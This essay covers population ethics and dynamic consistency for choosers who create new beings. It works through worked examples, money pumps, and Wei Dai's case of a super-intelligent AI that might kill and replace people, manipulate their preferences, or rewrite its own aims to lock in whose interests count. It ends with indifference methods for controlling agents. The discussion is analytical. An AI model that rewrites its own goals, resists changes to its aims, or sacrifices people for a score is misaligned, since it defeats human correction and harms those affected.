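# Consistent decision rules for choosers who create new beings

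## Who counts, and what it is for a later choice to contradict a plan

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting how many beings will ever live, and which ones. Decision theory studies how a chooser with given aims and beliefs should act. Both apply when a chooser creates someone new. Many people think a being's welfare bears on a decision only if the being already exists, or will exist, or would exist whatever anyone chose. A chooser who accepts a rule of that sort can change its own ranking of plans just by creating someone.

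A couple expecting a child next year can spend most of their money on themselves or save most of it for the child's schooling. Suppose that the same child is born either way, that a person starts to exist at birth, and that the couple know how each plan would turn out. If they spend, their combined lifetime welfare is 100 units and the child's is 40. If they save, the figures are 90 and 70. The couple count only people who exist. Before the birth, only the two of them count, so they rank spending first, by 100 to 90. After the birth, all three count, so by the same rule they rank saving first, by 160 to 140, although they have learned nothing new about the child or the money.

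Choices that determine who exists are more common than this domestic case suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a person's identity depends on a particular sperm and a particular egg, so shifting a conception by even a few moments very probably produces a different child. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Over enough generations, a transport policy determines which people are born and live with its results.

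### Rules about whose welfare counts

Welfare here means how well someone's entire life goes, which is how Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, use the word. Zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor not worth living, and the units are a convenience. A history is a complete course of the world from start to finish, including everyone who ever lives in it. A population rule says whose welfare counts, and how much, when a chooser ranks histories or options. Five such rules matter most:

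- Presentism counts only beings who exist at the time of choice.
- Actualism counts only beings who exist at some time in the history that in fact comes about.
- Necessitarianism counts only beings who will exist whichever option the chooser takes.
- The total view ranks histories by the summed welfare of everyone who ever lives in them.
- The critical-level view takes the same sum but first subtracts a fixed amount, α, for each life.

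If a history contains *n* lives with an average welfare of *w*, its value is *n* × *w* on the total view and *n* × (*w* − α) on the critical-level view.

The rules disagree in the following case. A woman alive now will have a first child whatever she does, and will have a second only if she chooses a larger family. With the small family, she and the first child each have a welfare of 50. With the larger one, she has 53, the first child 40 and the second child 20. In this example, α is 15, and presentism, actualism and necessitarianism each add up the welfare of the people they count.

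| Rule | Small family | Larger family | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism (the woman) | 50 | 53 | Larger |
| Necessitarianism (the woman and first child) | 100 | 93 | Small |
| Actualism, if the small family comes about | 100 | 93 | Small |
| Actualism, if the larger family comes about | 100 | 113 | Larger |
| Total view | 100 | 113 | Larger |
| Critical-level view | 70 | 68 | Small |

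Actualism needs two rows because the second child counts only if she is in fact born. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, regards this as a structural fault because which of two histories is better should not depend on which of them happens. She finds a different fault in necessitarianism, which is that its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. While the small family remains possible, the second child's welfare does not count. Once that option has lapsed, every remaining option contains her and she counts in full. A necessitarian's ranking can therefore also change over time, though it does not in the savings case, where the child was coming anyway. In that case, every rule listed except presentism ranks saving first from the beginning.

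*Week 3*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, traces presentism to the idea of a "moral club" of one's contemporaries, and actualism to the thought that merely possible people have no interests to protect because there are no such people. Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of presentism and calls actualism perhaps the most popular of the three. Presentism is still worth studying because it produces the change of ranking in its simplest form.

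### Two intuitions about creating people

Much of the appeal of these rules comes from neutrality, the claim that adding a being with a good life is, other things equal, neither required nor forbidden. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Presentism, actualism and necessitarianism can all explain why a couple who stay childless have passed up nothing they had reason to do. The child they might have had does not count under presentism because it does not exist now, under actualism because it never will, and under necessitarianism because it would have existed only if they had chosen to have it.

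The procreation asymmetry is the view that there is reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. Presentism and necessitarianism do not imply this on their own, because they give no weight to either the misery or the happiness of a possible child.

Many people find both claims obvious, but others reject them. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill report that utilitarians are largely united against the wider family of views that try to capture these claims. One objection is that if happy lives make no difference to the value of an outcome, a future full of wonderful lives is no better than a future in which different people have mediocre ones. Another is that a simple version of the asymmetry ranks an empty world above a world of excellent lives in which a rare disease makes a few people's lives not worth living. It does so because it counts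 the few bad lives against that world but doesn't count the excellent lives in its favor.

Neutrality is also hard to state in terms of better and worse. Suppose that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding her at welfare 5 and adding her at welfare 100 are each as good as not adding her, so they must be as good as each other, and they plainly are not. Greaves credits this argument to John Broome. It does not rule out a weaker reading of neutrality, on which the larger and smaller populations are not comparable. Someone who rejects neutrality need not accept a duty to have children. On the total view, the fact that a child would have a happy life is a reason to have the child, but other reasons may easily outweigh it.

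### A tree with two steps

A decision tree sets out a problem as a series of choice points, where each branch leads to an outcome or a further choice. Before the birth, the couple can now also put the money into an annuity, a contract that pays the two of them and that they cannot cancel. The fee lowers their welfare by 3 units. If they do not sign, they choose between spending and saving the money after the birth.

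| Path | Couple | Child | Total they count before the birth | Total they count after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the annuity | 97 | 40 | 97 | 137 |
| Stay free, then spend | 100 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Stay free, then save | 90 | 70 | 90 | 160 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses a tree of the same shape for Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home but expects their song to make him stay. The rope that ties him to the mast corresponds to the annuity.

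A naive chooser starts on the path that now looks best, assuming that it will follow through. The naive couple stay free, intending to spend. Once the child is born, they save instead and end up on the path they had ranked last.

A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them. It works back from the end of the tree, a method called backward induction. The sophisticated couple see that they will save if they stay free. Their real options before the birth are therefore worth 97 and 90, and they sign.

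A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it. The resolute couple stay free and then spend, as they had decided to, although by the time they do it their own rule ranks saving higher by 20 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory is doubtful that this makes sense. If keeping one's word matters to the couple, the entry argues, that concern should already be in their ranking of the outcomes, and if it is not, they are choosing against what they prefer all things considered. It also points out that defenders of resolute choice usually have in mind people with unusual attitudes to risk, not people like Ulysses whose attitudes change on the way. Philosophers such as Edward McClennen and David Gauthier reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports, that rationality consists in following the way of deliberating that serves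 one best overall, even where it tells against the best single act. (Timeless decision theory, on which one chooses as if settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever it runs, departs further still from act-by-act choice.)

### Changing a ranking and learning something

Dynamic inconsistency is ranking the options in a later choice one way in advance and another way when the choice arrives, without learning anything relevant in between. Revising a plan because of new information is not inconsistent. Suppose the couple plan to spend, but save instead after a doctor tells them that the child will need costly treatment. If someone had asked them a year earlier what they should do after such a diagnosis, they would have said to save. The plan "spend, unless the child is ill" was available from the start, and saving carries it out.

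Decision theorists have an exact version of this for beliefs. A chooser who becomes certain of some fact *E* should hold each belief *A* with the confidence it previously gave to *A* on the supposition of *E*:

P_new(*A*) = P_old(*A* | *E*)

The rule is called conditionalisation. Brian Skyrms showed that an otherwise orthodox sophisticated chooser who plans to learn in some other way will, in certain specially built problems, choose a strategy that is sure to be worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. A chooser who conditionalises never does this, so learning by the rule does not threaten consistency. The couple's original reversal is different. Before the birth, they want to spend once the child is here, given exactly the facts they expect. When the day comes, they want to save, only because it is now later and "everyone who exists" refers to three people instead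 of two.

Textbooks usually attribute dynamic inconsistency to impatience. For example, someone plans to save for retirement, but whenever a contribution is due, they come to prefer a small immediate treat to the distant pension. The couple's reversal has a different cause, since it could happen even if they were perfectly patient.

### Money pumps and rewriting one's own rules

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that returns the chooser to the starting point but with a sure loss. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) describe its victims as giving up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free.

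*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean who charges $20 for each swap can move the candidate from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then back to the full professorship, leaving the candidate $60 poorer. The scheme fails if the candidate foresees the last swap and so stops earlier.

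It does not defeat a version in which the dean asks for $20 at the outset to leave the first contract in place. A candidate who refuses will be offered the associate post and, after a second refusal, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that they would accept the assistant post at the end, and would therefore take the associate post before that. The first choice is therefore between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so the candidate pays.

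A naive version of the couple can be exploited in a similar way. They start with the savings plan. Before the birth, a broker offers to move them to the spending plan for 1 unit, and they accept because 99 is more than 90. After the birth, the broker offers to move them back for another unit, and they accept again because 158 is more than 139. They end up with their original plan, minus 2 units. The professor's case differs because Gustafsson holds the chooser's preferences fixed throughout, so the loss can be attributed to one set of preferences at one time. The couple lose because they act on one ranking before the birth and another after it, though neither ranking is circular.

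A chooser is reflectively consistent if, judging by its current aims and rules, it would leave them unchanged even if it could rewrite them. The couple fail this test. If they could decide before the birth how they would rank things afterwards, they would choose to go on counting only themselves, and would give up as much as 10 units to ensure this.

### Does inconsistency matter?

The case for saying yes is easiest to see in the annuity. If the couple sign it, they get 97 and the child gets 40, whereas staying free and spending would have given them 100 and the child the same 40. The fee makes nobody better off, and the couple would agree on that both before and after the birth, yet sophisticated reasoning leads them to pay it. Where no binding contract is on sale, each year's decisions undo the last year's instead. The couple hurry to spend money before the birth so that it cannot be saved,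 then economise afterwards to make up for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some hold that Ulysses is rational when he has himself tied up but not over the voyage as a whole, because a better sequence of choices was available to him. The same could be said of the couple.

But a change of ranking may be the proper response to a change in who exists. Parents who start to weigh a child's schooling against their own holidays do not usually see this as a weakness they should have guarded against. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes the general point with a known result. Under one standard form of dynamic consistency and some mild assumptions, the preferences of the first period are decisive for all time. The paper's view is that a generation should not have to carry out its ancestors' wishes.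 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice allows that inconsistency may be inevitable after a transformation so deep that no lasting concerns remain. *Money Pump with Foresight* raises a more basic doubt about whether being exploitable must count as proof of irrationality at all.

How far the worry about ancestors extends depends on whose welfare the first ranking counts. If the couple had counted the child from the start, their earlier ranking would have governed the later choice and the child would have had no complaint. The dispute is therefore about when a claim begins. Someone who thinks the child's welfare mattered all along will say that the couple's first ranking was mistaken and that the birth revealed the mistake. A presentist has to say that each ranking was right when the couple held it, and that the couple before and after the birth are like two parties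 with different aims. This view is coherent, but even two such parties can see that the annuity is a waste, since both rank staying free and spending above it. They fail to avoid it because the earlier couple cannot hold the later couple to the bargain.

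## Counting only the beings who exist now

Part of presentism's appeal comes from a more drastic case in which the chooser, unlike the couple in the savings case, can replace people with others. Wei Dai raised this case for preference utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is good to the extent that it satisfies people's preferences, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong. Three years earlier, a user of another forum had asked whether, on that view, it would be easier to change the preferences than to change the universe. Wei Dai imagined a super-intelligent AI that follows a rule, U, which ranks each history by adding up how well it satisfies the preferences of everyone who exists in it.

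Suppose two people are alive, and each reaches a satisfaction of 50 if the AI leaves them alone. If it kills them, each ends with 10, and it can then create four people with simpler wants who reach 40 each. Rule U scores leaving them alone at 100 and replacing them at 180. The AI might also keep the original two alive and persuade them to be content with the world as it is.

Rule U has the form of the total view, with satisfied preferences in place of welfare. The total view recommends replacement, as do other views, but presentism does not. According to *Repugnance and replacement*, many consequentialist views, including many that try to capture the intuitions behind neutrality, in principle endorse killing people against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings, even if the victims would have had excellent lives.

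Wei Dai's second rule, U', applies presentism to preferences. It adds up satisfaction only for the people who exist at the time of decision, so in the example it gives 100 to leaving them alone and 20 to the replacement. It also blocks the persuasion, provided that the AI judges each history by the preferences people have now and not by those it could talk them into. The drawback is that the AI's ranking of histories depends on a list of people that changes whenever someone is born or dies.

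### When the ranking reverses

Write u_i(*h*) for how well being *i* fares over its whole life in history *h*. At time *t*, a presentist gives that history the value

V_t(*h*) = Σ u_i(*h*), summed over every being *i* that exists at *t*.

Take two plans, *a* and *b*, that are both still open at some later time. A being's stake in *a* is the amount by which it fares better under *a* than under *b*, and is negative if it fares worse. The later lead of *a* over *b* is then

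later lead = earlier lead + newcomers' total stake in *a* − total stake in *a* of those who have died.

If nobody dies in the meantime, the ranking reverses exactly when the newcomers would lose more from *a* than the incumbents would gain. In the savings case, the couple gained 10 units from spending and the child lost 30, so spending went from 10 units better than saving to 20 units worse. If the child had stood to lose only 8, the couple would have kept to their plan. Affection can also prevent a reversal, because parents whose own lives go better when their child does well have less to gain from spending.

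Deaths can reverse a ranking without any births. Suppose a grandmother wants the family orchard kept after she dies. Keeping it is worth 5 units to her, while each of her two heirs would gain 2 from selling it. Keeping the orchard leads by 5 to 4 while she is alive, but selling leads by 4 to 0 once she dies and is no longer counted. This reversal requires that events after a person's death can affect how well her life went. If they cannot, she has no stake in any choice still open after her death, and her death doesn't change the ranking.

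Some rules stop counting people while they are still alive. Calvo and Obstfeld (1985), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes*, found this in a criterion that Paul Samuelson had used in 1968. In Samuelson's model, each person lives for two periods, and a planner adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone born from the current date onward. The sum excludes people who are already old. Each time the planner makes a new plan, it therefore wants to give the old nothing, even though it had planned to provide for them one period earlier, when they were young and counted. Samuelson avoided this reversal only by requiring the planner to take the old generation's consumption as given.

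### Alice and Bob

In the savings case, the couple faced one decision about money. A presentist who faces two decisions, one before a birth and one after it, can end up following a course of action that is not ranked first either before or after the birth.

Alice is alive, and Bob will be born whatever anyone does. A presentist trustee, whose own welfare is not at stake, acts for whoever exists at the time. The trustee chooses between *u* and *v* before Bob's birth, and between *x* and *y* after it. Options *u* and *x* each give Alice 1 unit of welfare and Bob nothing, while *v* and *y* each give Bob 2 units and Alice nothing.

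| Path | Alice | Bob | Total the trustee counts before the birth | Total the trustee counts after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, then *x* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *u*, then *y* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| *v*, then *x* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| *v*, then *y* | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

At the start only Alice counts, so the trustee plans *u* and then *x*, and carries out *u*. Once Bob is born, continuing with *x* would give a total of 2 and switching to *y* would give 3, so the trustee switches. Alice ends up with half of what she would have had under the plan, and Bob with half of what he would have had if the trustee had counted him from the start.

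A trustee who foresees all this reaches the same outcome as a naive one. Working back from the end, it sees that it will choose *y* after either opening move, since *y* adds 2 units to the later total and *x* adds 1. Its options are therefore *u*-then-*y*, worth 1 to Alice, and *v*-then-*y*, worth nothing to her, so it picks *u*. To get *x* as well, it would have to control the later choice. Wei Dai expected that an AI able to modify itself would do this by permanently fixing the list of people who count.

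In this version, every path that is worse for either Alice or Bob is better for the other. The only complaint against the trustee is that it first follows one ranking and then switches to another. With slightly different payoffs, the same reasoning leads to a path that is worse for Alice and no better for Bob than another available path.

### Governments that answer to the living

A chooser that can foresee later choices but not control them can also distort what it does now. In *Future-biased government*, Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) study a line of governments that each hold office for one period and maximise a weighted sum of the welfare of the generations then alive. Everyone lives for two periods, so each government serves one young and one old generation. In the simplest version, people care only about their own consumption.

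If the two generations have equal weight, each government divides current consumption equally between them. Today's government gives no weight to people who will be born next period, so it would like today's young, who will be old by then, to consume everything produced in that period. But it can predict that the next government will count the newcomers, give them half of consumption, and save some of the output.

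Today's government cannot give those future old people a larger share, but it can enlarge the total. If people care strongly enough about keeping their consumption even over their lives, the government invests more than it otherwise would, so that the future old receive half of a larger total. If it can instead pass a pension law that is costly to repeal, it does so, even though the law slows growth. Later governments keep the law even though it has made them poorer, because repealing it would not bring back the lost investment.

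Impatience makes a chooser favour consuming now, but when the time comes, these governments save more than their predecessors wanted.

Affection between the generations does not remove the problem here either. In Gonzalez and colleagues' model, parents care about their children, and through them about all later generations, but children do not care about their parents. Suppose that parents give their children's welfare 0.8 of the weight of their own, and that the government gives the young and the old equal weight. In the model, a unit of benefit to today's old is then worth 0.56 of a unit to the next generation of old people, while a unit to that next generation is worth 1.25 units to the generation after it. But when the next generation becomes the current old, the 1.25 drops to 0.56. This happens because the young do not care about the current old, and the government has to give the young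 some weight.

### Before someone exists, their misery costs nothing

In all these cases the newcomers' interests conflict with someone else's, but presentism also changes its ranking when there is no conflict. Suppose a presentist can arrange the same atoms overnight into either a happy person or a sad one. The choice doesn't affect the welfare of anyone now alive, so this evening the presentist is indifferent. Tomorrow morning the presentist will no longer be indifferent, because the new person will exist and their interests will count.

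Suppose the happy life is worth 50 and the sad one −50, and arranging for the happy one takes 1 more unit from the presentist. If the presentist can turn the sad person into the happy one the next morning by giving up 20 units, a naive presentist keeps the 1 unit tonight and gives up the 20 tomorrow. One who looks ahead gives up the 1 unit tonight, but only to avoid losing 20 later. If the sad person cannot be changed later, looking ahead provides no reason to give up the unit, and a presentist creates the sad person to keep it. Looking ahead therefore protects new beings here only when their later claims would take something from those who already exist.

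Most people would say that it may not matter whether a couple have a child, but that if they do, they should do their best for her. In *The Value of a Person*, Broome and Morton (1994) show how hard this is to express as a ranking. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a welfare of 1, or the same child with a welfare of 2, and their choice affects nobody else. If having the child at either level is exactly as good as having no child, we get the contradiction that Broome found in neutrality.

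A presentist escapes the contradiction. Before the birth, all three histories are equally good, and after it, the child's having 2 is better than her having 1. Each ranking is coherent by itself, and the two don't contradict each other because they hold at different times. But the presentist must accept the indifference in the guest bedroom case.

Broome, who wrote this half of the paper, gives another example in which that loss is greater. Parents with one child are considering a second. Without a second child, the first has a welfare of 5. With one, the parents can divide their resources unequally, giving the first child 6 and the second 1, or equally, giving each child 4. The parents' own welfare is the same throughout. As presentists, they at first count only the existing child's welfare, so they rank the unequal division first, at 6, then having no second child, at 5, then the equal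 division, at 4. If they have the second child, they count both children and switch to the equal division, which they had ranked last, because its total is 8 rather than 7.

Foresight does change what these parents do. They see that if they had a second child, they would choose the equal division, so they compare 5 with 4 and stop at one child. Their only reason for not having the second child, whose life would have been good, is that they would then treat the two children equally.

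The economist Partha Dasgupta reached the same choice by different reasoning. On his theory, which of two histories is better depends on whose point of view one takes, and each population gives its own members extra weight. A population first finds the best history for each possible set of people, judged by that set's own total. It then compares those best histories from its own point of view. The equal division beats the unequal one at the first stage. At the second stage, having no second child beats the equal division if outsiders count for less than a quarter as much as members.

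Broome objects that this procedure gives the earlier ranking little role. If the parents could settle the division before conceiving the second child, they plausibly ought to choose the equal one. He asks what it then means to say that the unequal division is better from the point of view of the people who exist beforehand. That ranking was supposed to express what is morally better, not just what is in those people's interest.

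A presentist can answer that the parents should lock in the unequal division while they can. This answer is consistent, but it goes well beyond the intuition that made presentism attractive, which Broome describes as the thought that a child has no interest in being created. It does not follow that, once her parents have decided to create her, she has no interest in how she will live.

### Is the birth a piece of news?

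A presentist may still deny that any of this is dynamic inconsistency, arguing that people revise their plans when they learn things and that a birth is new information.

But the trustee knew from the beginning that Bob would be born, when, and what each option would give him. Making the birth uncertain does not help the defence either. Suppose Bob had only an even chance of being born. A presentist asked beforehand what to do if he was born would have answered *x*, since only Alice counted then. Once he is born, the same presentist chooses *y*. The trustee therefore goes against an instruction that he would have given in advance, whereas the savings couple carry out theirs when they learn of the doctor's diagnosis.

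The same problem arises in economic models with uncertain lifespans. In the economy that Calvo and Obstfeld describe in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (1988), nobody knows how long any one person will live, but the size of every age group at every date is certain, so a planner for the whole economy learns nothing new as time passes. The planner counts the unborn as well as the living, yet it can still come to want to change its plans. People in the model discount their own later years, and one natural way to add up their welfare measures an unborn person's life from the date of birth and a living person's remaining life from today. As people grow older, the starting point for measuring their lives moves forward, and their weight relative to the unborn rises. If people discount at 2 per cent a year, the remaining years of a 30-year-old count about 1.8 times as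 much, relative to those of the unborn, as they did in a plan made before that person's birth. The planner then wants to change what it had set aside for them. Calvo and Obstfeld attribute such reversals to reasons that the economist Strotz first discussed in 1956. Presentism is the extreme case, in which a person's weight jumps from zero to full at birth.

A better version of the defence treats the birth as a moral discovery. Parents often say that they did not understand how much a child could matter until they held one. That may well be true, and a couple who had not expected it would have learned something. But the presentist in these examples can say in advance exactly how much the child's welfare will count and from what day. If the couple are certain that they will come to believe that the child's welfare matters, and that they will be right, they have no reason to wait for the birth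 before believing it. They should therefore count the child now, which means giving up presentism.

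## What such a chooser does when it can rewrite its own aims

A presentist can foresee each reversal, and if it can rewrite its own aims, it can prevent them. Wei Dai argued that an AI following the presentist rule U' should notice this immediately. It would replace U' with a fixed-date rule, which counts only beings who existed at a named date, however much later the choice comes. This third rule, U'', adds up satisfaction only for the people who existed at T0, the moment of the rewriting.

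### Choosing a successor

Rewriting one's aims is a choice like any other, so a presentist judges it by how the resulting history goes for the people who exist now. The trustee who chooses between *u* and *v* before Bob's birth and between *x* and *y* after it can treat each possible set of aims as a successor that will make every choice. It predicts what each successor would do and ranks the results by Alice's welfare, since only Alice exists at T0.

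| Successor's rule | Path | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism, unchanged | *u*, then *y* | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed-date rule, with T0 before Bob's birth | *u*, then *x* | 2 | 0 |
| Total view | *v*, then *y* | 0 | 4 |

The trustee picks the fixed-date successor. The rewriting is worth 1 unit to it, so it would go ahead whenever Alice would lose less than 1 unit. It is easy to miss that a presentist would bind itself. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *Total Utility is Illusionary*, where a commenter gave the example of Alice and Bob, one participant at first denied this and later accepted it.

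The result doesn't depend on these particular payoffs. A successor that ranks histories exactly as the trustee does at T0 will take the best available path by that ranking, so no other successor can beat it. It does strictly better whenever newcomers would otherwise have reversed a later choice. The trustee has no reason to wait either, because tomorrow's trustee would lock in tomorrow's list of people. Nor does it need to bargain with its later self, because it can decide what that self will want.

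The argument assumes that a successor's aims affect the world only through its choices. If Alice hated being served by a trustee that would ignore Bob, the fixed-date successor could do worse.

This may seem to conflict with the standard claim that self-modifying agents preserve their aims. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent with a single fixed utility function (a numerical ranking of histories) never changes that function if it rewrites itself only for a strict gain. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for agents that foresee the effects of rewriting themselves and judge the future by their current utility function.

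The trustee reasons this way. It keeps its current ranking of histories, in which only Alice counts, and discards the instruction to make a new one whenever someone is born.

### Preventing Bob, or outvoting him

Suppose the trustee cannot rewrite its aims but can prevent Bob's birth, and *x* and *y* will still be available. Without Bob, only Alice counts at the second choice, so the trustee will choose *x* and Alice will end up with 2. Prevention is therefore worth 1 unit, the same as rewriting. If the trustee could do either, and rewriting required taking 0.6 units from Alice while prevention required taking 0.2, it would prevent the birth. It would do so even if Bob would have had an excellent life, because a presentist choosing before he exists gives his welfare no weight.

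The trustee could also get the outcome it wants by adding people. Suppose it can create Carol, who would gain 2 units from *x* and nothing from *y*. With all three alive, *x* adds 3 units to the total and *y* adds 2, so the trustee will choose *x*. Before either birth, the trustee therefore values creating Carol at up to 1 unit, only because of how she would change its later ranking.

Rewriting its aims removes the trustee's motives for preventing Bob and for creating Carol. Once the trustee has fixed its list, Bob's arrival cannot change the second choice, so the trustee will never do anything for Bob's sake, though he gets to exist.

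### A consistent rule with an arbitrary date

The fixed-date trustee is reflectively consistent. It ranks histories at every later date as it did at T0, so by its own standard, rewriting its aims could not improve them. It also avoids the waste presentism causes. If the savings couple had fixed their list before the birth, they would have had no use for the annuity.

Everyone born after T0 loses out, because a fixed-date chooser never takes their interests into account, while a presentist does once they exist. The presentist in the earlier example could arrange the same atoms overnight into a happy person or a sad one. If it created the sad person, it was willing to give up 20 units the next morning to make them happy. A chooser whose T0 fell on the previous evening would never give up even 1 unit to do so.

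The rule gives stranger results as the people on the list die. If events after a person's death can affect how well their life went, the chooser eventually acts only for the benefit of people who have died. If they cannot, the rule ranks all the chooser's options equally once the last person on the list has died, even those that would help or harm people who are still alive.

The date on which the trustee fixes its list is also hard to defend. Suppose Bob is born on a Wednesday and the second choice comes on Saturday. A trustee that gains the power to rewrite itself on Monday fixes a list with only Alice on it, and Bob gets nothing, whereas one that gains the power on Friday includes them both, and Bob gets 2. Both trustees are reflectively consistent, so consistency cannot settle which list is right. Wei Dai doubted that anyone drawn to utilitarianism would want the preferences of whoever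 was alive at some arbitrary moment to shape the whole future.

Some commenters on his post were less worried. They argued that people alive today care about future people, so a rule that counts today's preferences already gives future people some weight. One added that bringing in anything else would be just as arbitrary.

In the example, this works only if Alice cares enough about Bob to gain more than half a unit from each unit he gains, because choosing *y* takes 1 unit from her and gives him 2. If she cares less than that, he gets nothing. A new being that nobody alive at T0 cares about would have no protection.

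### The objection that "current" is ambiguous

Another commenter replied that an AI would rewrite itself like this only if someone had programmed it badly. U' is a function of time, and U'' is a different function that keeps the value U' had at the start. An agent that really had the time-dependent aim would see that the two assign different values to the same future. The commenter concluded that the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

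This is true of one kind of chooser, a trustee that judges each choice, and anything it does beforehand to influence that choice, by the welfare of the people who will exist when the choice comes. By this standard, *y* is worth 3 after *u* and *x* is worth 2. Binding itself to *x* would therefore lose 1 unit, so the trustee would leave its aims unchanged.

But unlike a presentist, such a trustee gives weight, before Bob is born, to how the second choice will affect him. A presentist chooses Monday's actions, including any edits to its own aims, for the people who exist on Monday. The commenter hasn't found a mistake in the presentist's reasoning, because the trustee follows a different rule.

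The different rule also has problems, because it counts Bob in the second choice from the beginning but not in the first. The trustee therefore still starts with *u*, which gives Alice 1 unit, even though *v* would have given Bob 2. Under this rule, a loss to Bob matters if an act after his birth causes it, but not if an act before his birth causes the same loss.

The rule also needs careful wording, because a chooser that judged the future by whatever aims it had at the time could do very well by giving itself aims that any outcome would satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* finds that agents built to optimise their momentary utility at every step have an incentive to modify themselves.

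The same difficulty can arise without any births. Another commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested an AI that would judge each act by people's present preferences, ignoring how the act would change them, and then use the new preferences for its next decision. It would decide whether to industrialise a traditional society by what its members wanted beforehand, then serve what they wanted once industrialised. Someone asked what would stop this AI from immediately rewriting itself to care only about people's present preferences. The proposer also faced other objections and conceded that the idea did not work as it stood.

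### Weights that start at zero

Work on collective preferences generalizes the fixed-date result. It starts from the problem of how to combine several aims when some give more weight to the future than others, which doesn't involve births.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis imagines someone who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play but cuts the value of work by only a tenth. Playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, working from the start is worth 3.00, and playing for ever is worth 1.00. The person therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the same comparison holds every day, so they play for ever, which is the worst of the three options.

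The remedy is to multiply each aim's weight by its own discount factor each day. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, against 2.68 for playing one more day first, so the person starts work as planned.

Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives a rule of the same kind for a group whose members save and consume together but differ in patience. If member *i* has weight θ_i and discount factor δ_i, the member's weight in the next period is

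θ_i(next) = θ_i δ_i / Σ_j θ_j δ_j

If two members start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights will be about 0.64 and 0.36 one period later. After ten periods, the less patient member's weight will be about 0.3 per cent. Because the rule multiplies weights, a weight of zero stays at zero, and Alcalá remarks that a member with zero weight has in practice left the group.

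A presentist gives Bob a weight of 0 before his birth and 1 afterwards, and no multiplier turns 0 into 1. If the trustee starts from its ranking before the birth and updates consistently, it arrives at the fixed-date rule.

Strictly speaking, however, neither theorem covers Bob, because neither model was built for newcomers. Alcalá assumes a finite group of members who live for ever, and the model's other assumptions keep any weight that starts above zero from reaching zero. Pitis also assumes a fixed, finite list of individuals. Each individual's preferences and the combined ranking must obey the standard axioms of expected utility and be dynamically consistent, and the combined ranking must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Each individual's preferences must also make some difference to the combined ranking, which excludes a weight of zero.

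The conclusion about zero weights still holds under much weaker assumptions, without discounting or members who live for ever. Suppose Bob's welfare makes no difference to how the trustee ranks *x* and *y* in advance. Dynamic consistency requires the trustee to rank them the same way when the choice arrives, so Bob's welfare can make no difference then either.

The full theorems are harder to extend because they require every individual to have preferences over all the prospects. Philosophers dispute whether a history in which someone never exists can be better or worse for that person than one in which they exist.

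If the first ranking gives newcomers no weight, consistency preserves that verdict, which helps explain why the first period can be decisive for all time. Pitis notes that even if every generation gets some weight, a finite run of early generations still decides the outcome when there are infinitely many generations and their utilities are bounded. For example, suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with utilities between 0 and 1. All the generations after the tenth can together change the total by less than 0.001, so if one option leads another by more than that over the first ten generations, later generations cannot reverse the ranking.

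Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the weights inherited from the past gradually fade and each new generation's own weights are mixed in. Suppose that in each period after his birth, Bob's new weight is 90 per cent of his old weight plus 10 per cent of a full weight. His weight is then 0.1 after one period, 0.19 after two and just over half after seven. Since *y* gives Bob 2 units and leaves Alice 1 unit worse off, the trustee would choose *x* if the second choice came within the first six periods, and *y* from the seventh onwards.

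This compromise deliberately gives up some consistency. In Pitis's example, a person's tastes shift over ten days from constant play to occasional play. With the same 90 per cent mix, the later tastes eventually outweigh the earlier ones, but the plan's value by the first day's standard falls only from 3.200 to 3.105, because the person on the first day cares little about the distant future. The trustee, by contrast, does not discount the future, so Alice's loss counts in full however late it comes. Even a small loss gives the first chooser a reason to rewrite the mixing rule, if it can, so that the old weights never shrink.

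### Removing the motive to resist

Another approach lets the aims change and removes the chooser's reason to prevent the change. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes methods for controlling agents that pursue rewards. Some make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence whether the event happens. Others make the agent behave as if a particular event could never happen, or switch its reward function while it acts as if it did not expect the switch.

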